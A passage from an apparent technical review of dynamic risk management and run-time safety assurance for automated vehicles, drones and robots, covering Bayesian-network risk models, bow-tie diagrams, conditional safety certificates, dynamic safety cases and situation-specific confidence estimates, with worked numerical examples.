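| Without dropout | 32 | Five networks with predicted variance | 0.0013 | 17.67 | 6.00 |
| Without dropout | 1 | Five networks with predicted variance | 0.0014 | 17.33 | 4.00 |
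| Without dropout | 32 | One network without variance | 0.0571 | 8.33 | 5.00 |
| Without dropout | 1 | One network with predicted variance | 0.0005 | 15.16 | 4.38 |

The model with dropout in perception flew furthest, passing 12% more gates than the next best model at the lower noise level and 54% more at the higher one. The two models differ only in the perception stage. Both draw 32 samples, but the second draws them using a variance that its perception network predicts, so the comparison isolates what epistemic uncertainty in perception contributes. However, Arnez and colleagues say the differences in performance are not significant, and with 18 flights on six tracks, a few early crashes could change an average considerably. They think the drone would benefit more if it used the whole distribution of commands instead of just the mean.

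The model that flew best had the second-highest calibration error of the five, 14 times that of the simplest probabilistic model. Arnez and colleagues attribute this to the control networks never having seen such varied inputs in training. They name the third model in the table as the worst calibrated, but their own figures show that the model without a predicted variance had about 40 times its error. They also measured calibration on images from ordinary flights, not on the displaced gates, so it is unclear how far the drone's uncertainty could be trusted when the flying became difficult. A developer who adds uncertainty to one component probably has to retrain the next one on uncertain inputs and then recalibrate the final output.

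The experiment also showed why a manager needs more than a threshold on the final uncertainty. Arnez and colleagues compared 200 images with one gate, 200 with no gate and 200 with several gates. Uncertainty tended to differ between the groups, but the ranges overlapped, so any single threshold would miss some difficult scenes or raise alarms in easy ones.

### Monitors, a Bayesian network and a behaviour tree

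For this reason, Arnez and colleagues propose a framework with three blocks, but they did not build or test it in this study. The gate counts measure the effect of passing uncertainty along the pipeline, so they are not evidence that the framework works.

The first block consists of monitors, small programs that each check one property and return a verdict. A monitor might check whether a sensor is working, whether an image resembles the training data, or whether a commanded speed is within the permitted range. Engineers can write the rules for these checks by hand or learn them from data.

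The second block is a Bayesian network, which combines the verdicts into probabilities of critical events such as a collision. Arrows link the network's variables, running from causes to effects, and each variable has a table of its probabilities given its causes. Experts draw the arrows, often starting from a conventional analysis of how the system can fail, and the probabilities come from data. The network can also receive the components' outputs directly, as distributions. Multiplying the probability of each event by its severity gives the current risk.

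The third block, a behaviour tree, picks the response. It is a branching list of conditions and actions that the software works through repeatedly, in order of priority. One branch might stop the drone if the risk is too high, and a lower-priority branch might follow the neural network's commands. Arnez and colleagues give the example of a separate behaviour for finding a gate when none is in view. In their tests, the neural network tended to turn the drone clockwise and move it to the right in that situation, a pattern it had learned from its training data. A deliberate search could bring the drone back to a scene that its networks can handle.

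*Skeptical Dynamic Dependability Management for Automated Systems* (Arnez, Ollier and colleagues, 2022) also addresses how to manage such systems. Monitors make mistakes too, so some scepticism about them is necessary, and a Bayesian network can take their error rates into account.

### A small network in numbers

Suppose that a drone's perception network handles one scene in ten badly. A monitor raises an alarm in 80% of those scenes and in 5% of the others. A range sensor detects whether an obstacle is within 2 metres. All the numbers in this example are invented, including the chance of a collision in the next second:

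| Scene | Obstacle near | No obstacle near |
|---|---|---|
| Handled badly | 20% | 1% |
| Handled well | 1% | 0.1% |

If the monitor raises an alarm, the probability that the network is handling the scene badly is

0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.08 / 0.125 = 64%

Without an alarm, it is 0.02 / 0.875, or 2.3%. Near an obstacle, the chance of a collision after an alarm is therefore 0.64 × 20% + 0.36 × 1%, or 13.2%. The same calculation for all four cases gives:

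| Monitor | Obstacle near | No obstacle near |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 13.2% | 0.68% |
| No alarm | 1.4% | 0.12% |

A collision is about half as likely when there is an alarm in open space as when there is no alarm close to an obstacle. A supervisor that reacted to the alarm alone would stop the drone in the safer of these two situations and let it fly on in the other. A behaviour tree could make the drone hover when the chance of a collision is above 5%, slow down when it is above 1%, and otherwise carry on. The drone would then hover only when there was an alarm near an obstacle, and would slow down near an obstacle when there was no alarm.

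Severity can change the order again. If hitting a person counts as 100 times worse than hitting a foam gate, a 0.12% chance of hitting a person is about as serious as a 13.2% chance of hitting the gate.

Many monitors produce a score instead of a yes or no. If a monitor gives a 70% probability that its alarm condition holds, software that rounds this up to an alarm calculates a collision probability of 13.2% near an obstacle. Weighting the alarm and no-alarm cases by 70% and 30% gives 9.6%. Arnez and colleagues want the network to accept such uncertain evidence, so that it doesn't discard information from the monitors and components.

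The network's estimate depends on its arrows as well as its probabilities. Suppose the drone has a second monitor with the same error rates, and neither raises an alarm near an obstacle. If the network models the monitors as independent, the chance of a collision falls from 1.4% to 1.1%. But if both use the same camera and always fail together, the second adds no information and the chance is still 1.4%. If more such monitors were wrongly modelled as independent, the estimate could fall towards 1% without any new evidence.

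A Bayesian network can represent a shared cause as a separate variable, so *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* uses one to estimate the risk that remains in a design. It presents fault trees and event trees, which trace the causes and consequences of a failure, as tools for a first indication of risk early in development. A shared cause can also link the chance of a failure to the harm it does. In one of the framework's examples, vehicle tracking quality and collision injuries depend on each other, which raises the overall risk. For instance, motorcycles may be harder to track than lorries, and their riders are less protected.

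### SINADRA: predicting what others will do

Much of the danger on the road comes from what other road users will do next. In *SINADRA* (situation-aware dynamic risk assessment), Reich and Trapp (2020) proposed using Bayesian networks to predict this behaviour. Many risk estimates extrapolate from how other vehicles are moving, so they change only after a driver has begun to brake or turn. SINADRA also uses the causes of such behaviour, including road layout, weather, traffic rules and what other road users are doing.

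*Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment* (Reich, Wellstein and colleagues, 2021) presents open-source software that assesses risk in four steps. The software first identifies the class of situation, such as following a car towards a crossing. A Bayesian network then predicts what the other driver intends to do. The software uses this prediction to generate a distribution of paths the other car might take, and finally rates the risk to its own vehicle. Reich and colleagues demonstrated it in CARLA, a driving simulator, by estimating the risk that the vehicle in front would brake.

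An invented example shows the advantage over extrapolation. The car ahead is driving at a steady speed towards a pedestrian crossing. Suppose that drivers brake within the next two seconds 2% of the time if nobody is waiting there and 50% of the time if somebody is. If the pedestrian detector gives a 90% probability that a person is waiting, the chance of braking is

0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 2% ≈ 45%

The following car can increase its distance before any brake lights come on. But if the detector mistakes the person for a signpost and gives only a 1% probability that it is a person, the risk estimate falls to about 2.5%, when the true figure is 50%. A risk model that uses more information about the surroundings therefore depends more on perception, whose errors are the reason management is needed.

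Engineers can build the prediction models from expert knowledge or learn them from data. Schneider and colleagues report that later work linked SINADRA's models to conventional safety analyses and applied them in a logistics system. They say that work on connecting the risk models to the operational design domain is still at an early stage. This connection is important because a driver's reaction to a waiting pedestrian may differ a lot between cities.

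### ReSonAte: accident diagrams with live rates

*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) starts from the bow-tie diagram, an established tool for analysing accidents. The diagram shows threats on the left, the "top event" (the moment at which control over the hazard is lost) in the middle, and possible consequences on the right. Barriers on the left are meant to prevent the top event, and those on the right to stop it from leading to harm.

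In the driving example, the threats are pedestrians crossing the road and other vehicles in the car's path. The first barrier is a neural network that steers and sets the speed from camera images. The top event is an approach to an obstacle at an unsafe speed. The second barrier is automatic emergency braking, which uses radar, and the consequence is a collision.

Engineers have long used such diagrams with fixed figures or none at all. In ReSonAte, the figures change with the current state, which includes component faults, the weather and the outputs of monitors. For a given state, the collision rate is

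rate of threats × chance that the network fails × chance that emergency braking fails

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car meets one threat a minute. In clear weather, the network fails to handle 5% of threats and emergency braking fails in 10% of those cases, so the car averages 0.005 collisions a minute. With a blurred camera and heavy rain, the network fails 40% of the time and braking 30%, which raises the rate to 0.12. If λ is the rate, the chance of at least one collision in a minute is 1 − e^(−λ), which is 0.5% in clear weather and 11% in the rain.

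To find the real figures, Hartsell and colleagues ran simulations in which only one threat could occur. For the network's response to a slow or stopped vehicle, they used 300 scenarios. They estimated the chance of success in each condition as

1 − (k + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of scenarios with that condition and k is how many ended in the top event. Two failures in 18 scenarios would give 1 − 3/20, or 85%. The additions of 1 and 2 prevent an estimate of exactly 100% when there were no failures. They did this for six yes-or-no monitors, which detect blur and blockage in each of three cameras, and fitted a curve for a seventh that measures how unfamiliar the scene is. They then combined the results as if the conditions were independent.

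ReSonAte also multiplies the barriers' probabilities of failure, which assumes that they fail independently within a given state. Rain is not a problem if the state includes it, because both probabilities can then change with it. But the formula underestimates the rate if the network and the radar often miss the same kind of obstacle. Bow-tie diagrams are less flexible than Bayesian networks. ReSonAte allows paths to meet only at the top event, so engineers cannot represent more complicated interactions.

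Hartsell and colleagues tested the estimates in CARLA, in 46 scenes with varied weather and added faults. Over 608 runs, the estimated and observed collision rates rose together, though the estimates were too high at rates above about one collision a minute. The changing estimates fitted the collisions better than a single fixed rate did (log-likelihood of −709.8 compared with −740.7), even though the fixed rate had the advantage of being calculated from the collisions in the same test.

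These cars crashed 0.829 times a minute on average, or about once every 72 seconds. The test therefore shows that ReSonAte can distinguish bad conditions from worse ones in a prototype, but not that it can estimate the very low crash rates required of a car on public roads. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that random simulations would rarely produce an accident in a more refined system, and propose deliberately searching for dangerous combinations of conditions. They used a few of 46 generated scenes to estimate the barrier figures and then reported validation on 46 scenes, so some training and test conditions may have been the same.

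The risk calculation takes about 0.3 milliseconds, but it needs the monitors' outputs first. On a desktop computer with four graphics cards, the neural network alone took 24 milliseconds per cycle, and the network and monitors together took 217. A car at 50 km/h travels 3 metres in 217 milliseconds. Most of the delay came from the monitor that detects unfamiliar scenes, so speeding up that monitor would help far more than simplifying the risk model.

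In a second example, a simulated underwater vehicle followed a pipeline while avoiding obstacles. When one of its thrusters weakened, the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 25%. The estimate fell to 15% after other software changed how the vehicle used its remaining thrust. Hartsell and colleagues describe this result as preliminary. A separate detector of weak thrusters triggered the change, so the example doesn't test whether decisions based on the risk estimate prevent collisions.

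### Three frameworks compared

| | Arnez and colleagues | SINADRA | ReSonAte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main inputs | Component outputs as distributions, monitor verdicts, surroundings | Features of the traffic situation | Faults, weather, monitor outputs |
| Risk model | Bayesian network | Bayesian network | Bow-tie diagram |
| Output | Probability and risk of critical events | Risk of an intended manoeuvre | Rate of collisions |
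| Intended response | Behaviour tree selects a behaviour | Vehicle adjusts its driving parameters | Vehicle follows a contingency plan above a risk limit |
| Test | None of the whole framework | Demonstration in a driving simulator | 608 simulated drives, one underwater example |

The frameworks complement each other more than they compete. For example, SINADRA could supply the rate at which other vehicles become a threat, and ReSonAte could estimate whether the car's own barriers would be enough. The approach of Arnez and colleagues would add a treatment of uncertainty that ReSonAte lacks. ReSonAte treats the car's weather information as correct, and its published version gives no confidence bounds on the risk. Hartsell and colleagues list both uncertainty about the state and its effect on the risk estimate as future work.

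The experiments for all three measured either how well a drone flies when its components share their uncertainty or how well an estimate matches the number of collisions. None compared the accident rates of vehicles with and without a manager that acts on the estimate. Work on real aircraft has come closer to linking risk estimates to action. Ancel et al. (2024) at NASA describe flight tests of autonomous drones that assess risk in real time and can carry out a contingency, either automatically or through the pilot. Their safety software runs independently of the autopilot, so the autopilot does not have to meet the same level of assurance.

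### Who validates the risk model?

A risk model can itself be wrong. At the moment, the people who build it usually also choose the features it uses, the assumptions for projecting them into the future, and the rule for rating the result. Hartsell and colleagues drew the diagram, generated the scenarios in their own scenario language, estimated the probabilities from them and tested the result in the same simulator. A different team with a different simulator would be more likely to notice a missing threat, such as a load falling from a lorry.

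How thoroughly the model must be validated depends on what it is allowed to do. An error mostly causes delay if the model can only make a vehicle more cautious than a conventional safety layer requires. If the model can relax a limit, underestimating the risk can cause an accident, so the model has to be as trustworthy as the limit it replaces. Trapp, Weiss and Schneider promised better performance than worst-case assumptions allow, and that benefit comes mainly from relaxing limits. Schneider and colleagues consider it an open research question whether safety measures for AI-based risk models can be as effective as those for conventional software. They expect that parts of dynamic risk management may not reach a high integrity level, and would keep a simple last layer of defence underneath.

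Independence assumptions can make a model look better validated than it is. Suppose each of two barriers works in all 300 of its simulated scenarios. ReSonAte's formula gives each barrier a 1 in 302 chance of failure, and multiplying these puts the chance that both fail at about 1 in 91,000, based on only 600 simulations. Using a 95% upper bound of 1% for each barrier instead gives 1 in 10,000. If both barriers could fail for the same reason, the data would support an upper bound of only about 1 in 100.

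Comparing the estimate with actual accidents is the most direct check, but it takes too long when accidents are rare, as test driving does. Breaking the accident into steps makes the estimate easier to check. If the car approaches an obstacle too fast once in 100 hours, a fleet can check that part of the model quickly. Engineers can then stage thousands of such approaches on a test track to measure how often emergency braking fails. The staged cases still have to resemble the real ones, since a foam dummy on a dry track may be easier for the radar to detect than the obstacles a neural network overlooks in traffic.

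People can also inspect a model's reasoning, if its form allows this. For example, an engineer can question an arrow in a Bayesian network or a missing barrier in a bow-tie diagram. Gereon Weiss and co-authors (2025) apply the same principle to a monitor that uses fuzzy rules to explain how operating conditions affect the reliability of perception. They evaluated it on recordings of real driving. Salvi, Weiss and Trapp had earlier emphasised that these effects are hard to predict, in *Adaptively Managing Reliability of Machine Learning Perception under Changing Operating Conditions* (2023). Inspection can reveal an implausible rule, but a reviewer may overlook a factor that the designer also missed.

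Developers disagree about how close the field is to solving this problem. Fraunhofer IKS's *Adaptive safety and performance management* promises that dynamic management makes such systems easy to validate at low cost. Adler (2020) wrote in *Assuring safety of autonomous systems* that it was unclear how to assure that an autonomous system will always understand its situation well enough to manage all risks. The published tests support Adler's caution. Schneider and colleagues, who work on these methods, wrote in 2024 that work to integrate the parts had only just begun.

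Validation also continues after release, because Hartsell and colleagues want to keep improving ReSonAte's probabilities with data from vehicles in use. An update could correct an estimate that was too low, but after a few lucky months without an accident, it could also lower one that was right. The safety case depends on these probabilities, so a person has to approve each update before a fleet acts on it.

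## How can a safety guarantee change after a system is released?

A safety guarantee can change on two timescales. Within seconds, software can switch to another version of the guarantee without new approval, but only to one that people prepared and checked before release. Over months, engineers can use a fleet's record to revise the safety case, which is the argument behind the guarantee. This can correct a mistake in the argument, but somebody has to judge the new evidence first.

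Safety guarantees usually take the form of a safety contract, which states what a component or system guarantees if certain assumptions hold. For example, a truck may guarantee that its reported speed is accurate to within 2 km/h as long as its wheel sensors work. If this is the only contract and a wheel sensor fails, other vehicles have no guarantee about the truck's speed, even if the truck can still calculate it from the engine.

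### Guarantees prepared in advance

A conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, lists several versions of a guarantee, from best to worst. Each version has its own conditions, which can be demands or run-time evidence. A demand is a guarantee that another system has to supply. Run-time evidence is anything a system can check with a yes or no while it runs, such as whether a sensor is healthy. A logical formula links the conditions to the guarantee, for example

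guarantee 1 = demand A AND evidence X AND evidence Y

The software selects the best version whose formula is true. Safety experts or an authorised body check the argument for every version before release, as they would for an ordinary certificate, so the machine never has to construct a safety argument itself.

*WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021; first published in 2015) presented ConSerts as a first step towards the Digital Dependability Identity. This is a machine-readable model of everything that matters for the dependability of a component or system, including its safety requirements and the arguments and evidence that it meets them. The manufacturer creates it during design, issues it with the product and keeps it up to date throughout the product's life. Companies that use different tools can exchange safety information in this one format without revealing how their products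 work inside.

Their example is a baler, a farm machine that controls the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it. At the time, this worked only for pairs of tractor and implement that the manufacturers had analysed together. With ConSerts, the baler's manufacturer takes responsibility for the whole combination and states what the baler needs from any tractor. When a farmer connects the machines, the sensors and the tractor determine their guarantees first, and the baler then derives its own from these.

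The baler's guarantee can also depend on its location. A stationary tractor must not start moving by itself. In fields near houses, where the analysis assumes that bystanders are present for 1–10% of the operating time, the function that prevents this must meet level *d* of the agricultural safety standard. Where bystanders are rarer, level *c* is enough. One version of the guarantee therefore allows full automation everywhere, and another allows it only in remote fields, which the baler recognises from its satellite position and a map. A third version, which is always available, rules out automated steering and automated starting from standstill. The position check must also be safe, which the example assumes.

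### The platooning case

Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, worked out ConSerts for a platoon of two trucks. A person drives the leader, and software controls the follower's speed. The follower has three versions of its guarantee:

| Follower's guarantee | Run-time evidence | Demand on the leader |
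|---|---|---|
| Safe platooning, high quality (short distance) | Radio delay below 300 ms, own speed measurement healthy | Speed wrong by at most 2 km/h |
| Safe platooning, medium quality | Same | Speed wrong by at most 4 km/h |
| No safe platooning | None | None |

The leader has a matching set of guarantees. It can guarantee its speed to within 2 km/h if the measurement from the wheels and the calculation from the engine speed are both healthy. With only the engine calculation, it can guarantee its speed to within 4 km/h.

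Suppose the wheel measurement fails on the motorway. The leader's best remaining guarantee is 4 km/h, so the formula for the follower's high-quality guarantee becomes false. The follower switches to medium quality and drops back. If the radio delay then rises above 300 milliseconds, the platoon has to break up.

The distance formula for trucks shows how much these changes increase the required distance. Overreporting the leader's speed is dangerous because the follower then overestimates how far the leader will travel while braking. At 70 km/h, with a leader that can brake at up to 9.81 m/s², allowing for an error of 2 km/h adds 1.1 metres to the distance, and allowing for 4 km/h adds 2.1 metres. The failed sensor therefore adds about 1 metre. The radio delay matters more, since the follower covers almost 6 metres in 300 milliseconds. The gap also takes time to grow. A follower driving 1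 km/h slower than the leader needs 3.6 seconds to fall back by 1 metre, so the high-quality distance needs some margin for the transition.

Reich and colleagues made the follower responsible for the platoon's safety because it is the only truck that can bring the platoon to a safe state when the radio link fails. The leader supplies its own speed because it can measure it much better than the follower can from behind. In their experience, a good rule is to pass as few guarantees between vehicles as possible.

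None of the conditions in this case is an uncertainty estimate from an AI component, though one could be. In 2024, Schneider and colleagues suggested that high uncertainty in perception could lower a vehicle's assessed capability and so increase the minimum distance between vehicles in a platoon. But a ConSert accepts only a yes or no, so an estimate just over its limit fails, however good the others are. Fixed shares of an uncertainty budget have the same drawback. Reich and colleagues left probabilistic reasoning about perception to future work, and four years later Schneider and colleagues still described it as something to investigate.

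### Configurations that nobody foresaw

Kabir and Papadopoulos, in *Computational Intelligence for Safety Assurance of Cooperative Systems of Systems*, object that engineers can prepare versions only for configurations they foresee, and connected cars and smart roads can combine in too many ways to foresee them all. They propose software agents that exchange information and work out whether the current configuration is safe, using models such as Bayesian networks stored in the Digital Dependability Identities.

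In the paper's example, three factory robots have to drill a hole, insert a screw and tighten it. If a robot's drill breaks, the model works out whether the current task assignment still works, whether another would, or whether production must stop. It gave the right answer in all six reported test cases. However, each robot has only eight possible combinations of working tools, so there are 512 states for the three robots and six ways to assign the tasks. An engineer could list all of these in advance, so the example doesn't show that the method can handle unforeseen situations.

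The disagreement is partly about authority. Schneider and colleagues want one system to organise each cooperation and take responsibility for it, as the baler and the following truck do. Kabir and Papadopoulos argue that no vehicle has that role in traffic as a whole. A platoon forms by agreement, so it can have a responsible member, but it is harder to say which of ten cars at a junction would be responsible. Kabir and Papadopoulos also want the agents to check their own models and suspend run-time certification when the models no longer match reality. This check would be useful in ConSerts, which cannot detect that the argument behind a version was wrong.

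### Safety cases that keep changing

If engineers have underestimated how often perception fails in the rain, every prepared version of the guarantee that relies on the estimate is wrong, and they have to revise the safety case. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli, 2015) describes a way to organise such revisions. A dynamic safety case links its claims to measurements from operation, so that engineers can notice a failing claim before it leads to an accident.

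Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, divide the work into an inner loop, which runs during a mission such as a flight, and an outer loop between missions. In the inner loop, software can react to a calculated number. The written argument exists mainly to convince people, so it should change only in the outer loop, and rarely. They point out that if an argument needs an update after operation has begun, it was invalid from the start.

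In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) developed an assurance measure for the inner loop. This measure is the probability that a stated property of the whole system holds, given what the system can currently observe. Their system was an unmanned aircraft taxiing along a runway in a flight simulator. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error from camera images, and a conventional controller steers. The property is that the aircraft's true position is within 2 metres of the centreline.

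A dynamic Bayesian network, which repeats the same set of variables for each time step, calculates the probability. In this model, the aircraft's true position at one step depends on its previous position, the neural network's previous estimates, the current image, and the output of a detector of unfamiliar images. The model gives the probability that the aircraft is in each of nine bands across the runway, and the assurance measure is the sum of the probabilities for the bands within the 2-metre limit. The model also predicts about two seconds ahead, roughly the time the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the limit.

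If the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%, the claim no longer holds. Other software uses the measure to tell the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop. A 30% chance of a collision would be alarming, but crossing the 2-metre line is only an early sign of trouble. Asaadi and colleagues relied on their industrial partners' judgement to choose a threshold that wouldn't stop the aircraft too often.

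The measure helped most where the neural network performed worst. In overcast weather, a network trained on clear-weather images detected only 1% of the cases where the aircraft was outside the limit. The Bayesian model detected 99% of them, but it also wrongly reported a violation in 20% of the cases where the aircraft was inside the limit. With a network trained on both clear and overcast afternoons, the model made no mistakes in three morning tests, while the network alone missed 5–15% of violations.

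These results come from simulated taxiing at constant speed. The Bayesian model also learned from about 37,000 images with known positions, and it used 280 decision trees to estimate the position from the same camera image. It is therefore partly a second AI component and needs assurance too. Asaadi and colleagues left assuring its software to future work.

### Updating the risk between missions

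For the outer loop, Denney and colleagues suggest a simple rule. If an event occurred m times in N past runs, its probability is p = m/N, and engineers should expect about kp more events in the next k runs. If they observe no more than that, they leave p unchanged. If they observe a larger number t, the new probability is

p′ = (m + t) / (N + k)

Suppose a backup for the taxiing network failed twice in 1,000 test runs, so its estimated probability of failure, p, is 0.2%. Engineers expect one failure in the next 500 runs. If they observe four, p rises to 6/1,500, or 0.4%. They put the new figure into a bow-tie diagram to recalculate the risk of the aircraft leaving the runway. If the risk has risen but is still below the approved target, they can improve a barrier or accept the increase. If it is above the target, the aircraft has to stop operating.

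The rule doesn't lower p after a good period, so a few lucky months can't weaken the safety case. But bad luck can raise p needlessly. When engineers expect one failure, there is a 26% chance of two or more even if nothing has changed, so about a quarter of such reviews would raise p.

Accidents are too rare for counting them alone to show whether a system is still safe. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024), which sets a target of one runway departure per million taxi runs, therefore also defines indicators for the steps that can lead to an accident, such as how often the system fails to disengage a faulty perception network. Each indicator consists of a measured quantity, a threshold and a measurement period.

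Denney and Pai's main concern is practical drift, in which a system moves away from its approved level of risk through a series of small, apparently harmless changes. On a dry, clear day, for example, an airport might let aircraft stray further from the centreline to shorten their time on the runway. If nothing goes wrong, the airport might keep the wider limit and later relax it again. Dynamic dependability management aims to trade safety against performance in each situation, and Denney and Pai warn that this may start such drift. They want a safety case to cover its worst credible effects.

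This is a strong objection to limits that people loosen during operation. It has less force against a ConSert, whose versions all pass a review before release, but only if engineers keep checking that each version's conditions still mean what they meant at the review. For example, a field that the baler's map marks as remote may have a playground next to it five years later.

Dynamic safety cases still have few practical applications, according to *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025). *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) finds that most approaches only weakly link monitoring to the verification done during design. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), the obstacles include too much incoming evidence, the difficulty of updating an argument automatically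 and a lack of common standards.

### Updating confidence in one claim

Denney and Pai's approach recalculates the risk of an accident. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, instead update how far the evidence supports a single claim in the argument. Subjective logic is a way of calculating with opinions that keep a lack of evidence separate from evidence against a claim. An opinion consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. After r successes and s failures, they are

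b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W)

W is usually 2. Uncertainty has a special meaning here. It measures how little evidence there is, not how likely an output is to be wrong. With no evidence, u is 1. The expected success rate is

E = b + a·u

where a is the rate that engineers would assume without any evidence, usually 0.5.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues applied this to a detector of traffic cones at roadworks. In design-time tests, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. They added some uncertainty because the test data might not be good enough. In simulated driving, they attached a safety performance indicator to the claim. The standard UL 4600 requires this type of measurement for checking a safety case. A video frame violates the indicator if the detector misses at least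 half of the nearby cones. Every ten frames, the software forms an opinion from the number of violations and uses it to update the claim.

Simply counting new results along with the old ones would react too slowly to violations. If two frames out of ten are violations, adding those ten results to the 2,440 from design time lowers the belief only from 0.956 to 0.955. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues therefore combine the new evidence with the old and then apply a penalty. The penalty moves part of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the indicator. In one simulated drive, a group of badly placed cones caused the belief to drop sharply and then recover slowly.

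The penalty makes the number useful as a warning, but engineers can no longer read it as a success rate because the method deliberately departs from ordinary probability. The method also treats successive windows as independent, although they may show the same cones. A more basic difficulty is that the indicator uses the simulator's record of every cone's position to identify missed cones. A real car has no such record, so the indicator would need a substitute, such as disagreement with another sensor or recordings that people label later.

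### CUBICS: a guarantee for each situation

A claim about a detector's average performance can be true even if the detector fails in fog. In CUBICS (August 2026), Herd and colleagues use subjective logic to keep a separate opinion for each set of conditions.

First, engineers divide the operational design domain into situations. They choose a few features of the surroundings and list the possible values of each. Each combination of values is one situation, so rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night give eight situations. The method assumes that the component's failure rate is roughly constant within each situation.

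Second, they write a safety contract for the component. Its assumptions are opinions about the current rain, wind and time of day, which the software multiplies to get the probability of each situation. Its guarantees are opinions about whether the component will work correctly in each situation. Multiplying assumes that the features are independent, which is often wrong. For example, if fog is more common at dawn than at noon, the product will underestimate the probability of a foggy dawn.

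Third, the software combines the guarantees into an overall one. It weights the expected success rate in each situation by the probability of that situation, and includes the uncertainty about both in the overall guarantee.

Fourth, it updates the contract as new results arrive. The current situation may be uncertain, so each result is split among the possible situations according to their probabilities. If Pᵢ is the probability of situation i, a success adds Pᵢ to that situation's success count rᵢ, and a failure adds Pᵢ to its failure count sᵢ. For example, if the detector misses someone when the software estimates an 80% probability of rain and a 20% probability of dry weather, the failure count rises by 0.8 for rain and 0.2 for dry weather.

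### The fog case

Herd and colleagues applied CUBICS to a detector's results on people in street images. The success rate in this case is recall, the share of people that the detector finds:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Belief | Uncertainty | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All results pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 | 0.650 |
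| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.578 | 0.0053 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.208 | 0.083 | 0.250 |

For fog, r + s + W is 5 + 17 + 2 = 24, so the belief is 5/24 = 0.208 and the uncertainty is 2/24 = 0.083. The expected recall is 0.208 + 0.5 × 0.083 = 0.25. An engineer who had only the pooled figure would expect the detector to find 65% of people, with almost no uncertainty, and would have no reason to restrict the car in fog.

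The 25% is a best estimate, not a guaranteed minimum. Each opinion in subjective logic corresponds to a probability distribution over the true rate. For these counts, there is a 90% probability that the true recall is between about 12% and 40%. The formula for uncertainty wrappers gives a similar result, with a lower bound of about 9% at 95% confidence. So 22 people are enough to show that the detector is much worse in fog, but too few to show how much worse. Even this assumes that the 22 results are independent, which they may not be if some of the people were standing next to each other in the same image.

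Other results depend almost entirely on the assumed rate a. For example, the test images contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS gives an expected recall of 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67, while a simple count would give 0%. Neither recall figure is a sound basis for a guarantee, but the high uncertainty at least shows that engineers need more data.

The overall guarantee for people has the same expected recall as the pooled figure, 0.653, but about 21 times the uncertainty. Herd and colleagues describe this as a more realistic account of what is known. The uncertainty is still only 0.0017, so an engineer would still have to look at the separate guarantees to see the problem in fog.

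### Choosing and recognising situations

Situations have to be defined narrowly enough to separate conditions where the detector works well from those where it works poorly. If it mostly misses people in dark clothing at night, a category for all people at night will hide this. But each extra yes-or-no feature doubles the number of situations. Ten features give 1,024 situations, so the 24,650 people in the test set would average 24 per situation, about as many as there were in fog. No set of situations can cover conditions that the engineers never thought of.

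Conditions can also change within a situation. CUBICS gives old and new results the same weight, so its estimate adjusts slowly if a camera deteriorates. If recall on clear days fell from 65% to 50%, the estimate would still be about 57.5% after another 4,242 results.

Recognising the situation correctly matters most when it is rare, because a few misfiled clear-day results are enough to inflate the estimate for fog. Herd and colleagues' formulas give both the recall and the uncertainty:

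| Share of clear-day results filed as fog | Results filed as fog | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| 1% | 64 | 0.51 | 0.030 |
| 10% | 446 | 0.63 | 0.0045 |
| 50% | 2,143 | 0.65 | 0.0009 |

Herd and colleagues write that uncertainty increases as more evidence is misfiled. Their formula, u = W / (r + s + W), gives the opposite result for fog, which gains the misfiled results. W is fixed, so u falls whenever a category gains results, whether or not they belong there. Uncertainty does rise for clear days, which lose results.

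This weakens their conclusion that misfiling makes the guarantees less specific but not overconfident. With 1% of the clear-day results misfiled, the expected recall in fog doubles while the uncertainty falls by almost two-thirds. An engineer who tests the most uncertain situations would then be less likely to choose fog, even though its estimate is now wrong. Herd and colleagues are right that the situations stay in the same order, since fog still has a lower expected recall than clear days. But a supervisor that compares the recall with a fixed requirement, such as 50%, would now accept the detector in fog.

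Fractional updates can cause the same error without any mislabelling. If the software gives each clear-day image a 1% probability of fog at dawn or dusk, the 4,242 clear-day results add about 42 results to that category, as in the second row of the table. Fewer than one in 1,000 people in the test set appear in fog at dawn or dusk, so even slight uncertainty about all the other images can add more results to the category than the real cases do. Engineers could leave out results when the situation is unclear, but they would lose data about conditions that are hard to recognise, which may also be those in which the detector does worst.

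The published experiments don't test the fractional rule. In a synthetic trial with eight situations and 5,000 results, CUBICS recovered the true failure rates, but the software always had the correct situation as input. For the street images, the situations came from labels in the dataset. A trial with a real weather classifier would measure the error in practice.

### From one component to a whole vehicle

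CUBICS covers a single component so far. In principle, a pedestrian detector's guarantee could become an assumption in the contract of the car's path-planning software, but Herd and colleagues leave such combinations to future work. ConSerts already pass guarantees between systems, but only in binary form, where a guarantee either holds or does not.

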